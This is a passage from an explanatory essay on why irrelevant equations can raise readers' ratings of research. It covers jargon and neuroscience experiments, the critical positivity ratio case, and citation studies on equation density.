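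Eriksson's main result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21, slightly below the median for the original papers. If it shrank in the same proportion as theirs did, the correlation would be about 0.08 and the average rating advantage about 2 points out of 100, instead of 4.7. An experiment with 200 people, like Eriksson's, would detect a 4.7-point advantage nearly nine times in ten but a 2-point advantage only about one time in four, so a replication of that size could easily fail even if the effect is real. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point advantage would require nearly 1,000 participants.

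This calculation is crude, because the median mixes effects that vanished with effects that barely changed. Eriksson's result may have better odds than the typical paper's, because its p-value of .004 is well below the usual threshold, while lucky results tend to fall just under it, and because the similar effect of irrelevant neuroscience has held up in many experiments. But the result comes from one sample, and Eriksson didn't report preregistering the analysis. It seems more likely than not that adding an equation like this one raises the average rating given by readers like these, but by less than 4.7 points. The difference between fields is less certain because it is based on smaller groups.

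Tyner and colleagues also warn against reading too much into any single replication. A replication may fail by chance or because of an unnoticed difference in method, and a successful one may repeat a flaw in the original. For instance, an exact rerun of Eriksson's experiment would not separate the effect of the equation from the effect of the claim to have built a model.

### The critical positivity ratio

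In a well-known case outside the laboratory, inapplicable mathematics passed peer review. In *Positive Affect and the Complex Dynamics of Human Flourishing* (2005), the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the consultant Marcial Losada argued that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions is above 2.9013. The paper appeared in *American Psychologist*, the main journal of the American Psychological Association, and hundreds of later papers cited it.

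The number came from three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

In Lorenz's model, X is the speed at which the fluid circulates, and Y and Z describe differences in temperature. The constants σ and b depend on the fluid and the shape of its circulating cells, and r is the strength of the heating. Losada had earlier applied the equations to business teams, with r as a team's "connectivity" and Z as its "emotional space". But he kept σ = 10 and b = 8/3, the values in Lorenz's example.

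With these values, steady circulation becomes unstable once r passes σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1), which is about 24.74. The steady value of Z there is r − 1, or about 23.74. Losada converted Z into a ratio of positive to negative emotion by subtracting 16 and multiplying by 3/8. This gives (23.7368 − 16) × 3/8 = 2.9013.

In *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking* (2013), Nick Brown, Alan Sokal and Harris Friedman found no justification for assuming that emotions obey Lorenz's equations. The threshold ratio for flourishing also depends on constants that Lorenz used to illustrate the behaviour of a fluid. Changing one of them, σ, from 10 to 7 would raise the threshold to 3.6.

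The equations are real mathematics and the arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that they describe human emotions failed. Fredrickson and Losada also had daily reports of emotions from 188 students. Those they classed as flourishing had average ratios above 2.9, while the others averaged less. That difference doesn't depend on the equations, but it doesn't establish a tipping point, since two groups can have different averages without a threshold between them. *American Psychologist* later withdrew the mathematical model and the predictions based on it. Fredrickson accepted that the model was in doubt but maintained that other evidence still linked higher ratios to better mental health.

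The case shows that mathematics with no connection to its subject can pass review at a leading journal and go eight years without a full published refutation, but it doesn't show that the equations helped the paper succeed. Fredrickson was already a prominent researcher, the message was appealing and practical, and "three to one" is easy to remember. The reviewers might have accepted the paper for its data alone, or despite equations they didn't follow. Many later papers may have cited it only for the general idea that positive emotions should outnumber negative ones.

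The case also cannot show how often this happens. It is famous because three people checked the mathematics and published what they found. It is not known how many papers reviewers have rejected for bad mathematics, or how many published papers contain bad mathematics that no one has noticed. To find out whether the equations made a difference, someone would have had to send the paper to some reviewers with the equations and to others without them.

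## Why would an equation impress a reader who cannot check it?

There are at least six possible explanations for the nonsense math effect, and they differ on when an equation should help.

| Explanation | What the reader does | When an equation should help |
|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | Assumes the equation supplies a step the text lacks | When the text has a noticeable gap |
| Inferred expertise | Takes the equation as a sign of a competent author | With any text, good or bad, by an unknown author |
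| Length | Treats more text as more content | As much as the same amount of padding would |
| Processing fluency | Prefers what is easy to read | Never, since it should lower ratings |
| Guru effect | Takes obscurity for depth | When the reader already trusts the source |
| Reasonable inference | Uses equations as a rough guide, because good papers contain them more often | When equations are costly to produce and look relevant |

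Several of these explanations could apply at once. A reader might infer that the author is an expert and therefore assume that the equation fills a gap. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with scientific jargon, neuroscience or difficult prose, so applying it to equations is an extrapolation.

### Gap-filling

*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine preregistered experiments with 6,698 people. Earlier research had seemed contradictory, with some studies finding that jargon makes explanations more satisfying and others that it makes them harder to understand. Cruz and Lombrozo noticed that the studies with favourable results tended to add jargon to poor explanations, while those with unfavourable results tended to replace plain words with jargon in fairly complete ones.

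Their first three experiments varied both things. About 730 people in each rated explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. One question was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The circular explanation was that burning the candles changes how bladder cells replicate, leading to bladder cancer. This hardly goes beyond the question. The jargon version specified that the change was in "base excision repair", one of the ways a cell mends its DNA. The complete explanation was that the candles release chemicals that attach to genetic material and damage it, so that cells multiply out of control. A minimal explanation gave only part of this mechanism.

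The figures below are changes in the average rating compared with the same explanation in plain words.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

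The three changes of 0.10 or less are not statistically significant. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying, and it never made an explanation easier to understand. The gain was less than half of the difference in satisfaction between circular and complete explanations, so people still preferred an explanation with real content.

Cruz and Lombrozo proposed that people can tell when a circular explanation is missing something, but assume that technical terms supply the missing part. To test this, they asked 1,014 people to what extent each explanation had gaps. Adding jargon to a circular explanation made people report fewer gaps and raised their satisfaction by 0.80 points. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate step, the drop in perceived gaps accounted for a little over half of the increase in satisfaction.

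People might have learned something from the jargon, so the next experiment used invented words. For example, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Circular explanations still became more satisfying, and perceived gaps now accounted for nearly all of the effect. The increase was about 0.4 points, roughly half of what real jargon had produced. This may be because real terms contain recognizable hints, such as the word "repair", or because some people found the invented ones suspicious. The comparison is rough because different people took part in each experiment.

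Another version presented the explanations as social media posts, with invented jargon and no recognizable hints. Each of 1,012 people rated one post, after seeing two others to get used to the format. The effect was about 0.3 points. This helps interpret Eriksson's result, because it suggests that technical material can raise ratings even when people don't score both a version with it and a version without it.

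The mediation analysis has a weakness. People were randomly assigned to see jargon but not to notice gaps, so those who liked an explanation for some other reason might have reported fewer gaps. Cruz and Lombrozo therefore tried to make the gaps more obvious. After rating an explanation, people had to spend at least 30 seconds answering a question about the missing step, such as how dangerous chemicals change cell replication, and then rate the explanation again. For circular explanations, the advantage of jargon fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55, according to the paper's statistical model. When another group wrote their own explanations instead, the advantage fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5.

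Asking people to re-rate something right after a question they cannot answer may hint at the response the experimenters want. But writing an explanation slightly raised satisfaction with the plain circular versions, so people were not marking everything down. The results support the gap-filling account, though about half of jargon's advantage remained. Either many people still hadn't noticed the gap, or jargon also works in some other way.

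Cruz and Lombrozo cite Eriksson's experiment and suggest that formulas could play the same role as jargon, but they did not test formulas. Eriksson's abstracts were also not circular, since both reported real evidence. Gap-filling could still apply to them because an abstract leaves out most of the reasoning, and Cruz and Lombrozo think people might let jargon make up for other defects, such as weak evidence. If gap-filling explains Eriksson's result, adding an equation should raise the perceived quality of an abstract with a missing step but have no effect once the step is restored. Eriksson did not vary whether a step was missing.

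Research on irrelevant neuroscience fits the gap-filling account less well. In the first experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, irrelevant neuroscience helped good explanations about as much as circular ones. The good explanations were short and may have had gaps too. But the minimal explanations in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments also had gaps, and jargon did not make them more satisfying. It is not known whether the effect of equations is more like that of jargon or neuroscience.

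### Inferred expertise

Writing mathematics takes training, so a reader may see an equation and conclude that the author is competent, even without believing that the equation adds anything to the argument.

Cruz and Lombrozo also asked participants how expert the source of each explanation seemed. Jargon raised perceived expertise for both circular and complete explanations, though more for circular ones. But it made only the circular explanations more satisfying, which suggests that perceived expertise alone isn't enough to make an explanation satisfying.

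Expertise could still be part of the answer. A reader can judge whether the steps of a complete explanation are plausible, but has little basis for judging a circular one except who seems to have written it. Filling in gaps also seems to require some trust. Cruz and Lombrozo think their results probably depend on people assuming that the jargon is legitimate and relevant, and people can more easily assume this when the author seems to know the subject.

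Inferred expertise may matter more in Eriksson's experiment than in theirs. An expert author does not make a circular explanation any better, but Eriksson asked participants to judge the quality of research they could not see, and a competent researcher is more likely to have done that research well.

### Length

Weisberg and colleagues found that padding an explanation raised its ratings about as much as adding neuroscience did, but the effect of length was statistically significant for only one of their four topics. Women rated long explanations higher than short ones (0.38 compared with −0.03 on a scale from −3 to +3), whereas men rated them about the same. The researchers had not expected this difference and could not explain it.

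Length cannot explain the effect of jargon in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments. When they replaced plain words in a circular explanation with jargon without changing its length, satisfaction rose by 0.40 points. Adding jargon to complete explanations lengthened them from about 40 words to nearly 60 but did not make them more satisfying. Length could still have contributed a little to the nonsense math effect, because Eriksson had no filler sentence for comparison.

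### Why does ease of reading predict the opposite?

Processing fluency is how easy it feels to perceive, understand or remember something. *Fluency shapes evaluations* (Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo, 2025) reviews a large body of research showing that people usually prefer things that are easy to process. They like names that are easy to pronounce, for example, and are more inclined to believe statements that are easy to read. One theory is that ease feels mildly pleasant because it tends to go with familiarity and order, and that people carry this feeling over to whatever they are judging.

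An equation with unexplained symbols is about as hard to read as text can be. A lay reader can't work out what it means and may not know how to say it aloud. If ease of reading were all that mattered, Eriksson's sentence should have lowered ratings, especially among people without mathematical training.

Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, found such a penalty for long words. In a survey of 110 Stanford students, 86 percent admitted to using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then took extracts from six applications to study English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. A second version changed only every third such word. Seventy-one students each read one extract and rated their admission decision from −7 (certain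 rejection) to +7 (certain acceptance). The originals averaged 0.67, the partly altered extracts −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1. Students who found an extract harder to understand were less willing to admit its author, which accounted for much of the difference.

The reported test of this experiment's three versions gives a p-value of about .09, although the paper states that it is below .05. The simpler correlation between complexity and rating does have a p-value below .05. Automatic replacement also produces awkward sentences, which would deserve lower marks even if they were easy to read.

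Oppenheimer tested whether automatic word replacement had simply spoiled the text by reversing the procedure on the abstract of a sociology dissertation, using a thesaurus to replace words of nine letters or more with shorter synonyms. If replacement itself did the damage, the altered abstract should have done worse. But students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 after reading the simplified abstract and 4.26 after reading the original, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

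Oppenheimer and Eriksson both made a sociology abstract harder. Oppenheimer's longer words lowered ratings of the author's intelligence, while Eriksson's added equation raised ratings of the research's quality. The studies measured different things, but they also changed the text in different ways. Long words throughout a passage make all of it harder to understand, whereas an equation at the end leaves the rest as readable as before, and a reader can notice it and move on.

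Readers who struggle with an equation may also not hold the difficulty against the author, because their own lack of mathematical training is an obvious explanation. In another experiment, Oppenheimer found that when a text was hard to read for an obvious and irrelevant reason, readers made allowances for it and even overcompensated.

The jargon results suggest that ease of reading matters but that something else can outweigh it. Replacing plain words with jargon made complete explanations less satisfying, as fluency research would predict. The same change made circular explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, perhaps because the jargon seemed to fill a gap in the explanation and this mattered more to readers than the added difficulty. An equation could have both effects, in which case a long or forbidding one might lower ratings even when a short one raises them.

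Difficulty can also make a text more impressive. Winkielman and colleagues argue that the effect of difficulty depends on what people believe it means, so a reader may take an easy text as the work of a skilled writer or of a simpleton. In three studies by Jeff Galak and Leif Nelson, hard-to-read text seemed of higher quality when people thought its source aimed to inform than when they thought it aimed to entertain, according to the abstract reprinted in kitchen table math's *The virtues of opaque prose* (2013). Research papers aim to inform, so this may help to explain why an equation can impress readers of an abstract. But because the theory allows difficulty to either raise or lower ratings, it is hard to test unless researchers measure people's beliefs about difficulty beforehand.

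### The guru effect

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) tried to explain why readers often judge obscure writing by famous intellectuals to be profound. The argument starts from ordinary conversation, in which people expect a remark to be worth the effort of understanding it. One example in the French version, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), is a train that leaves "22 minutes after 16:54". This gives a traveller the same information as "17:16" but takes more work to understand, so it is normally a worse answer.

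People tend to give up on a stranger who is hard to follow, but when they trust the speaker, they assume the extra effort will be rewarded. Sperber describes a child whose teacher says that cucumbers are 95 percent water. This puzzles the child, who thinks of water as something that flows, yet the claim seems worth thinking about because the teacher made it. The child will eventually understand it, but Sperber argues that readers of some philosophy may never reach a clear interpretation and may treat the obscurity itself as evidence of depth.

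Readers who trust an author can interpret an obscure passage generously, and then trust the author more because the passage seems deep. Sperber argues that across a whole population this cycle can lead to runaway overappreciation. His essay relies on examples and a theory of communication, and reports no experiments.

Sperber's account does not fit Eriksson's experiment closely, since the participants did not know who had written the abstracts. They may have trusted researchers in general, but that is much weaker than admiration for a particular thinker. In Cruz and Lombrozo's experiment, jargon made social media posts more satisfying even though the posts came from made-up usernames, so technical language can impress people without a famous author.

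Obscure language may not be necessary to impress readers either. Weisberg and colleagues compared explanations that used technical terms such as "fMRI" and "parietal lobe" with others that referred simply to brain scans and brain areas. Both kinds received an average rating of 0.29 on the scale from −3 to +3, compared with −0.03 for explanations that did not mention the brain. If mathematics works in the same way, a plain statement that the researchers built a mathematical model might impress readers as much as the equation does.

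Inferred expertise and the guru effect predict opposite results for famous authors. If an equation works by showing that an unknown author is competent, it should do little for an author readers already consider brilliant. If the guru effect is responsible, the equation should help the famous author most.

The closest test is another of Oppenheimer's experiments, in which 39 students read one of two English translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Half were told the author's name. The harder translation lowered the author's rated intelligence from 6.5 to 5.6 out of 7 when students knew it was Descartes, and from 4.7 to 4.0 when they didn't. Knowing the author was famous didn't reduce the drop, contrary to what the guru effect would suggest. But with only about ten students in each group, the experiment is too small to rule out a guru effect, and the harder translation may simply have been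 worse. Both translations were also possible to understand, so the result is weak evidence about passages that readers can't understand at all.

### When is it reasonable to be impressed?

Sperber gives the example of Bob, a mathematics student whose teacher proves that there is no largest prime number. Bob doesn't follow the proof but accepts the result because the teacher says it is a proof. This is sensible, since a reader who ignored all signs of expertise would often do worse than one who used them.

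How much an equation should count depends on how often it appears in good and bad work. Suppose that 30 percent of strong papers and 20 percent of weak ones contain a formal model. The rule for updating on this evidence is:

odds of strength after seeing a model = odds before × (share of strong papers with a model ÷ share of weak papers with a model)

Here the factor is 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5. In a pile of 100 strong and 100 weak papers, 30 strong and 20 weak ones have a model. A paper picked at random has a 50 percent chance of being strong, but one with a model has a chance of 30 in 50, or 60 percent. The lack of a model counts slightly against a paper, because only 70 of the 150 papers without one are strong, or about 47 percent.

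If strong papers deserve 80 points out of 100 and weak ones 50, these probabilities give a best estimate of 68 points for a paper with a model and 64 for one without. That 4-point difference is close to the 4.7 points Eriksson found. A difference of a few points therefore does not prove irrationality, although the figures here are invented and the similarity does not show that participants reasoned this way.

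#### When notation costs nothing

The factor of 1.5 depends on formal models being harder to produce for weak papers than for strong ones, or at least less common in them. An AI writing tool can add plausible notation to any paper in seconds. Suppose authors now add a decorative model to a quarter of the papers that lack one, strong and weak alike. Models then appear in 47.5 percent of strong papers and 40 percent of weak ones, and the factor drops to about 1.19. If they add one to half of those papers, it drops to about 1.08. Once every paper has a model, the factor is exactly 1, and the presence of a model no longer helps a reader tell strong papers from weak ones.

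The factor can even fall below 1. If half of the weak papers without a model add one but only a tenth of the strong ones do, models appear in 60 percent of weak papers and 37 percent of strong ones. The factor is then 37/60, or about 0.62, so a lay reader should think slightly less of a paper for having a model. A reader who can check the mathematics can still tell a useful model from a decorative one.

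Complex prose seems to have become a less reliable sign of quality now that researchers can write with AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. They measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and used statistical patterns in the abstracts to identify papers written with AI help. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR showed the same reversal.

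Kusumegi and colleagues did not measure equations, and their study cannot show that AI caused the reversal. Researchers who used AI may have differed from those who didn't, and reviewers may have marked papers down because they recognized AI prose. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality. The data end in June 2024, when AI tools were much weaker than they are now. Still, one would expect the reversal if polished prose once took effort and then became easy to produce, and there is no obvious reason why notation should be different.

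#### When the equation is out of place

The example also assumes that the model looks like part of the paper. A reader who notices that its symbols are undefined, or that it describes something the paper never mentions, knows more than that the paper contains a model. That reader's estimate should depend on how often strong and weak papers contain an equation like that. If 1 percent of strong papers and 4 percent of weak ones do, the odds that the paper is strong are multiplied by 0.25. Even odds fall to 1 to 4, which lowers the chance that the paper is strong from 50 to 20 percent. A reader who still gives the paper extra credit for the equation is making a mistake.

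There is some evidence that people notice when technical material is out of place. One of the four topics that Weisberg and colleagues used was the attentional blink, in which people miss something they are looking for because it appears too soon after something else. The irrelevant neuroscience in the explanation of the blink was in a separate sentence, and it did not significantly affect ratings in either of two experiments. Some participants complained that the explanation did not connect the brain areas to the blink. But this was only one topic, and Väth and colleagues found that neuroscience helped even though they always put it in a separate sentence.

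#### Are impressed readers irrational?

A reader who is impressed by an equation is not necessarily irrational. Cruz and Lombrozo make a similar point about jargon, which people may treat as a placeholder for knowledge that others have. In their first three experiments, jargon made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. Such readers may think more highly of an explanation without being more likely to believe it.

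Trusting technical language is harder to defend when the reader has better evidence at hand. Weisberg and colleagues showed people a good explanation and a circular one side by side and asked which was more satisfying. When neither mentioned the brain, people chose the good one 64 percent of the time. When only the circular one did, this fell to 52 percent. The drop came mainly from undergraduates. An undergraduate might have had reason to trust neuroscience in general, but could also see that the other explanation gave an actual reason. Of the written comments that mentioned the brain, 84 percent treated it as a strength. One person found an explanation more factual "because it is talking about brain parts and stuff".

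Trust in an author also cannot justify overestimating what one has learned. Cruz and Lombrozo asked people to predict how highly others would rate their explanation of a phenomenon before they wrote it. People who had read jargon expected higher ratings. New readers did give higher ratings to explanations that repeated the jargon, so the prediction would have been fair if people had repeated it, but only 22 percent of the explanations contained any. People who left the jargon out had expected it to raise their ratings by 0.79 points on the seven-point scale, but new readers rated their explanations only 0.14 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

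## Which readers are impressed, and when do equations put readers off?

In Eriksson's experiment, the equation impressed people from the humanities and social sciences more than people with technical degrees. Mathematical training may protect readers from meaningless mathematics, but a difference between degree fields can't establish this, because people in different fields also differ in many other ways.

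### Does mathematical training protect readers?

Equations are routine in engineering papers, so an engineer has little reason to think better of a paper for containing one, but a historian rarely sees them and may take one as a sign of unusual effort. Both can react this way without working out what the equation means. If equations impress historians because they are rare, engineers should be just as easily impressed by something rare in engineering papers, such as a quotation from a philosopher.

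People also choose their fields. Someone who found school mathematics easy, or who disliked taking things on authority, may have been more likely to study physics, and might have been unimpressed by Eriksson's equation even before starting the degree.

Both abstracts came from the social sciences, so the groups probably also differed in how well they knew the subject matter. Familiarity could have helped social scientists notice that the equation was out of place, in which case the benefit of training is larger than the gap between fields. But sociologists may also know that formal models carry prestige in their field and credit the abstract for including one. Eriksson did not ask participants how familiar they were with the topics, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

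To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign it at random. They could recruit students who have not yet specialized, teach half of them mathematical modelling for a term and the other half something equally demanding, such as a foreign language, and later ask everyone to rate abstracts with and without equations. Some of the equations should be relevant to their abstracts, because training protects students only if it helps them tell relevant equations from irrelevant ones. A course that made them suspicious of all mathematics would lower their ratings of both kinds.

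If ratings varied as much as they did in Eriksson's experiment, this experiment would need about 100 students in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 7.9-point gap Eriksson found between fields. One term is much shorter than a degree, so the gap may be smaller, and detecting one half as large would take about 400 students in each half. An easier option would be to compare applicants who narrowly passed the entrance examination for a mathematics programme with those who narrowly failed it, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways.

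An anecdote from machine learning suggests that mathematical training may not be enough to stop readers from being impressed by added equations. Reviewers in that field generally know a good deal of mathematics, yet the colleague who advised Lipton to add equations expected them to be impressed. This is one remembered remark, and Lipton and Steinhardt did not compare scores for the same paper with and without its equations. Reviewers may also have had good reason to reward mathematics, because a new theorem can be a real contribution.

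Still, the remark is plausible, and it doesn't contradict Eriksson's result. A trained reviewer with five papers to finish by Friday may be able to follow a three-page proof but decide not to, and then rely on appearances much as a lay reader would. Eriksson's equation needed almost no checking, since none of its symbols were defined. Training might therefore protect readers against obvious nonsense, but much less against a correct theorem that has little to do with the paper's main claim.

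### Do equations cost papers citations?

In *A Brief History of Time*, the physicist Stephen Hawking recalled a warning that every equation in the book would halve its sales. Fawcett and Higginson (2012) quoted the remark in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* and looked for a similar effect among scientists. For all 649 papers published in 1998 by three leading journals in ecology and evolution, they counted how often other researchers had cited each paper by May 2011. They also calculated the number of equations per page, counting only those printed on their own lines. The average was 0.43 and the highest was 7.29.

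Fawcett and Higginson found that papers received 22 percent fewer citations for each additional equation per page. The drop was 28 percent for equations in the main text, and they found no effect for those in appendices. They also classed the citing papers as theoretical or non-theoretical, mainly by whether the title or abstract contained the word "model". Citations from non-theoretical papers fell by 35 percent for each additional main-text equation per page. Theoretical papers did not cite equation-dense work less overall, and they tended to cite it more when it was long.

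These percentages probably exaggerate the effect for a typical paper. In Fawcett and Higginson's statistical model, the effect of equations can vary with a paper's length, and the 28 percent appears to be the estimate for a paper of zero pages. That estimate is equivalent to multiplying citations by 0.72, and each page raises this factor by about 2 percent. For a ten-page paper the factor is 0.72 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 0.88, which means 12 percent fewer citations. This result is rough because 1.02 is rounded and the change with length was not statistically significant.

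The evidence about appendices is also weak. The estimated effect was 1 percent fewer citations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer to 52 percent more. Moving equations to an appendix might gain an author readers, but the study doesn't show that equations there are harmless.

Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, objected that the analysis assumed the same effect in all three journals. Gibbons let the effect differ between journals, which fitted the data better, and estimated that citations in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes a good deal of theory, rose by a factor of 2.1 for each additional equation per page. That estimate is implausibly large and may have the same problem with length, but equations could well deter readers less where they are expected.

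Gibbons also pointed out that citations could drop either because biologists find equations hard to follow or because they are less interested in theory, which would be reasonable if most proposed theories turn out to be wrong. Papers with more equations usually contain more theory, so citation counts can't separate these explanations. Fawcett and Higginson had found a similar drop among the 247 papers with at least one equation, so the drop isn't just a difference between papers with and without mathematics. But a paper with three equations per page is probably still more theoretical than one with a single equation.

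#### The dispute with the physicists

Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, studied physics, where almost everyone has advanced mathematical training. They plotted citations against equation density for about 2,000 articles from *Physical Review Letters*, half from 2005 and half from 2010. When they sorted the articles into the same broad groups that Fawcett and Higginson had used in their graphs, citations seemed to decline slightly as equation density increased, but the decline seemed to vanish when they used finer groups.

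The physicists also reanalyzed the biology data. They thought the groups were arbitrary, the division into theoretical and non-theoretical papers was artificial, and the data were too noisy to support general statements. They noted that two of the most cited biology papers had about two and three equations per page. They deliberately left equations out of their own paper.

In reply, Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, explained that they had used the groups only to draw the graphs, and that their statistical model had used the exact density of every paper. They added that two exceptions say little about a trend across 649 papers, and that the 22 percent drop did not depend on the division into theoretical and non-theoretical work. Then they applied the same kind of model to the physicists' data. The figures, from their *Statistical Analysis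 of the Effect of Equations on Citations* (2016), cover 1,906 articles:

| Articles included | Fewer citations per additional equation per page | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6% | 2% to 10% |
| With fewer than 100 citations | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| With fewer than 100 citations and at least one equation | 5% | 1% to 9% |

Nearly all of these articles are four pages long and none has an appendix, so the problem with length does not apply to them. In *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016) maintained that the data were too noisy to show a clear correlation.

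Higginson and Fawcett make the stronger statistical argument. Equation density is nearly useless for predicting how often physicists will cite a particular article, but average citations can still fall as density rises. Similarly, people of the same height vary widely in weight, but taller people still weigh more on average.

The physicists have a better argument when they question whether equations cause low citation counts. Kollmer told Physics World, in *Do physicists avoid reading papers with lots of equations?* (2016), that the correlation might reflect differences in size between theoretical and experimental research fields. An equation-dense article about a topic that only 50 people study will attract few citations even if all 50 enjoy it. Higginson and Fawcett calculated that 45 moderately cited, equation-dense articles would have received 476 more citations between them if their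 authors had halved the density of equations, but this is true only if the equations caused the shortfall.

#### Are physicists less put off than biologists?

In 2012 Fawcett suggested that equations might be less of a problem in fields whose students learn more mathematics, according to Times Higher Education's *Maths-heavy papers put biologists off*. The physics result fits this, since the drop was 6 percent in physics and 28 percent in biology. But the biology drop is only 12 percent if it is recalculated for a ten-page paper.

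The University of Exeter, where both researchers then worked, drew the opposite lesson in a press release, *Even physicists are 'afraid' of mathematics* (2016). The release suggested that better mathematical training would not help, because physicists already have plenty of it and still cite equation-dense work less. A mathematician writing in Scientific American, in *Scientists They're Just Like Us! They Don't Like Equations Either*, had already doubted that training was the answer, arguing that even people who understand equations don't enjoy reading pages of them.

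Training could still reduce the penalty without removing it. Comparing physics with biology has the same weakness as Eriksson's comparison of degree fields, because the two fields differ in many ways besides training. Physicists write shorter articles in *Physical Review Letters*, use nearly three times as many equations per page, and may skip an article because they lack time, even if they could follow every line.

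### Cicadas and prime numbers

In *The Explanatory Value of Mathematical Information in Everyday Explanations*, Chin-Parker, Cowling and Mei (2019) asked people to rate explanations that relied on mathematics to different degrees. This came closer to testing whether equations make readers think less of a text, which citation studies can't show. The study was partly motivated by some philosophers' argument that numbers must exist because certain scientific explanations depend on them. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary people find such explanations especially good.

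A standard example is the cicada, some species of which emerge every 13 or 17 years. One explanation is that these life cycles help cicadas avoid predators with shorter cycles. A predator with a three-year cycle meets a 13-year cicada only once every 39 years, but it would meet a 12-year cicada every time it emerged.

The researchers gave 173 Mechanical Turk workers one of four versions of this explanation. Half stated that 13 and 17 are prime numbers and used this to explain why cicadas and predators rarely coincide. The others made the same point without mentioning primes, explaining that 13 or 17 years can't be split evenly into periods of two years, three years and so on. Participants rated how well the account explained the life cycle on a scale from 1 to 9. The versions with primes averaged 6.06 and the plainer ones 6.67 (p = .05). People also found the versions with primes more complex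 (6.85 compared with 6.26).

The gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, and a p-value of .05 is weak evidence. The plainer versions also used mathematics, since they relied on division, but they avoided an abstract property of numbers that some readers may not have thought about since school.

Chin-Parker and colleagues also varied whether the explanation used a specific example, like the three-year predator, or a general one. The general version with primes used algebra to explain that a predator with a cycle of *x* years would threaten 13-year cicadas only once every 13*x* years. Ratings barely differed, averaging 6.41 for the specific examples and 6.32 for the general ones. This is no sign that algebra impressed anyone, but the general versions were also less concrete, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of notation. The sample was also too small to rule out a true difference of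 half a point in either direction.

Participants' self-rated comfort with mathematics was unrelated to how explanatory they found the text (r = −0.02). This doesn't rule out that comfortable readers respond differently to mathematics, because the correlation combines people who read about primes with people who didn't. If comfortable readers liked the versions with primes more than other readers did, and the plain versions less, these differences could cancel out. The paper doesn't report whether the gap between versions depended on comfort, and comfort with mathematics is not the same as training in it.

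Two smaller experiments by the same researchers suggest that simple mathematics can be an advantage. In one, 30 students chose between two explanations for each of four everyday puzzles. Asked why an editor can't divide 127 newspapers equally among three paperboys, 22 preferred "Because 127 is not divisible by three" to an explanation that one paper would be left over. Asked which fishing rod someone should buy with $30, only 5 chose an explanation that added up three unlabeled numbers over one that described the purchases. The newspaper explanation uses one familiar operation, while the fishing explanation requires the reader to work out what each number stands for.

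### How can equations both impress readers and put them off?

The findings do not necessarily contradict each other, because the studies differ in what readers did, how the mathematics got into the text, and whether it was relevant.

| Study | What readers did | How the mathematics entered the text | Was it relevant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson | Rated research | Added to a finished abstract | No | Higher ratings |
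| Fawcett and Higginson | Chose what to cite in biology | Part of the original paper | Presumably, in most cases | Fewer citations |
| Higginson and Fawcett | Chose what to cite in physics | Part of the original paper | Presumably, in most cases | Slightly fewer citations |
| Chin-Parker and colleagues | Rated an explanation | Replaced a plainer version | Yes | Slightly lower ratings |

Rating a text is different from choosing to use it. Eriksson paid people to judge two abstracts, and glancing at an equation took them a few seconds. A biologist looking for work to build on has to spend an afternoon on a paper's equations before using it, and is free to pick a different paper. Scientists can think a theoretical paper is excellent and still cite an easier one, so equations could raise a paper's perceived quality while reducing its readership.

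The effect may also depend on whether the mathematics is added to the text or replaces part of it. Eriksson's equation left the original abstract intact. In the cicada experiment, the prime numbers replaced a plainer account, as when jargon replaces plain words in a complete explanation and makes it less satisfying. The citation studies are harder to classify, but a paper with many equations per page has less room to explain them in prose. Fawcett and Higginson recommended adding explanatory text, which lowers the density without removing any equations.

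Irrelevant equations may put readers off less than relevant ones, which would help writers who use them to bluff. A reader who skips a relevant equation loses part of the argument, and working through it takes effort. An irrelevant equation can leave an impression of rigor without making the argument harder to follow, because readers can skip it and lose nothing.

This account fits the results, but no study in the table tests it. Eriksson's experiment differs from the others in several respects, and any of those differences might explain the opposite result. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding either a relevant or an irrelevant equation to the same abstract, then asking some people to rate the research and others to choose which of several papers they would read in full. If effort drives readers away, the relevant equation should count against the paper more when people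 are choosing than when they are rating.

### AI systems as readers

Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now among the readers who judge research. Researchers have tested how these models respond to a paper's presentation, and the results bear on irrelevant mathematics because an added equation is partly presentation.

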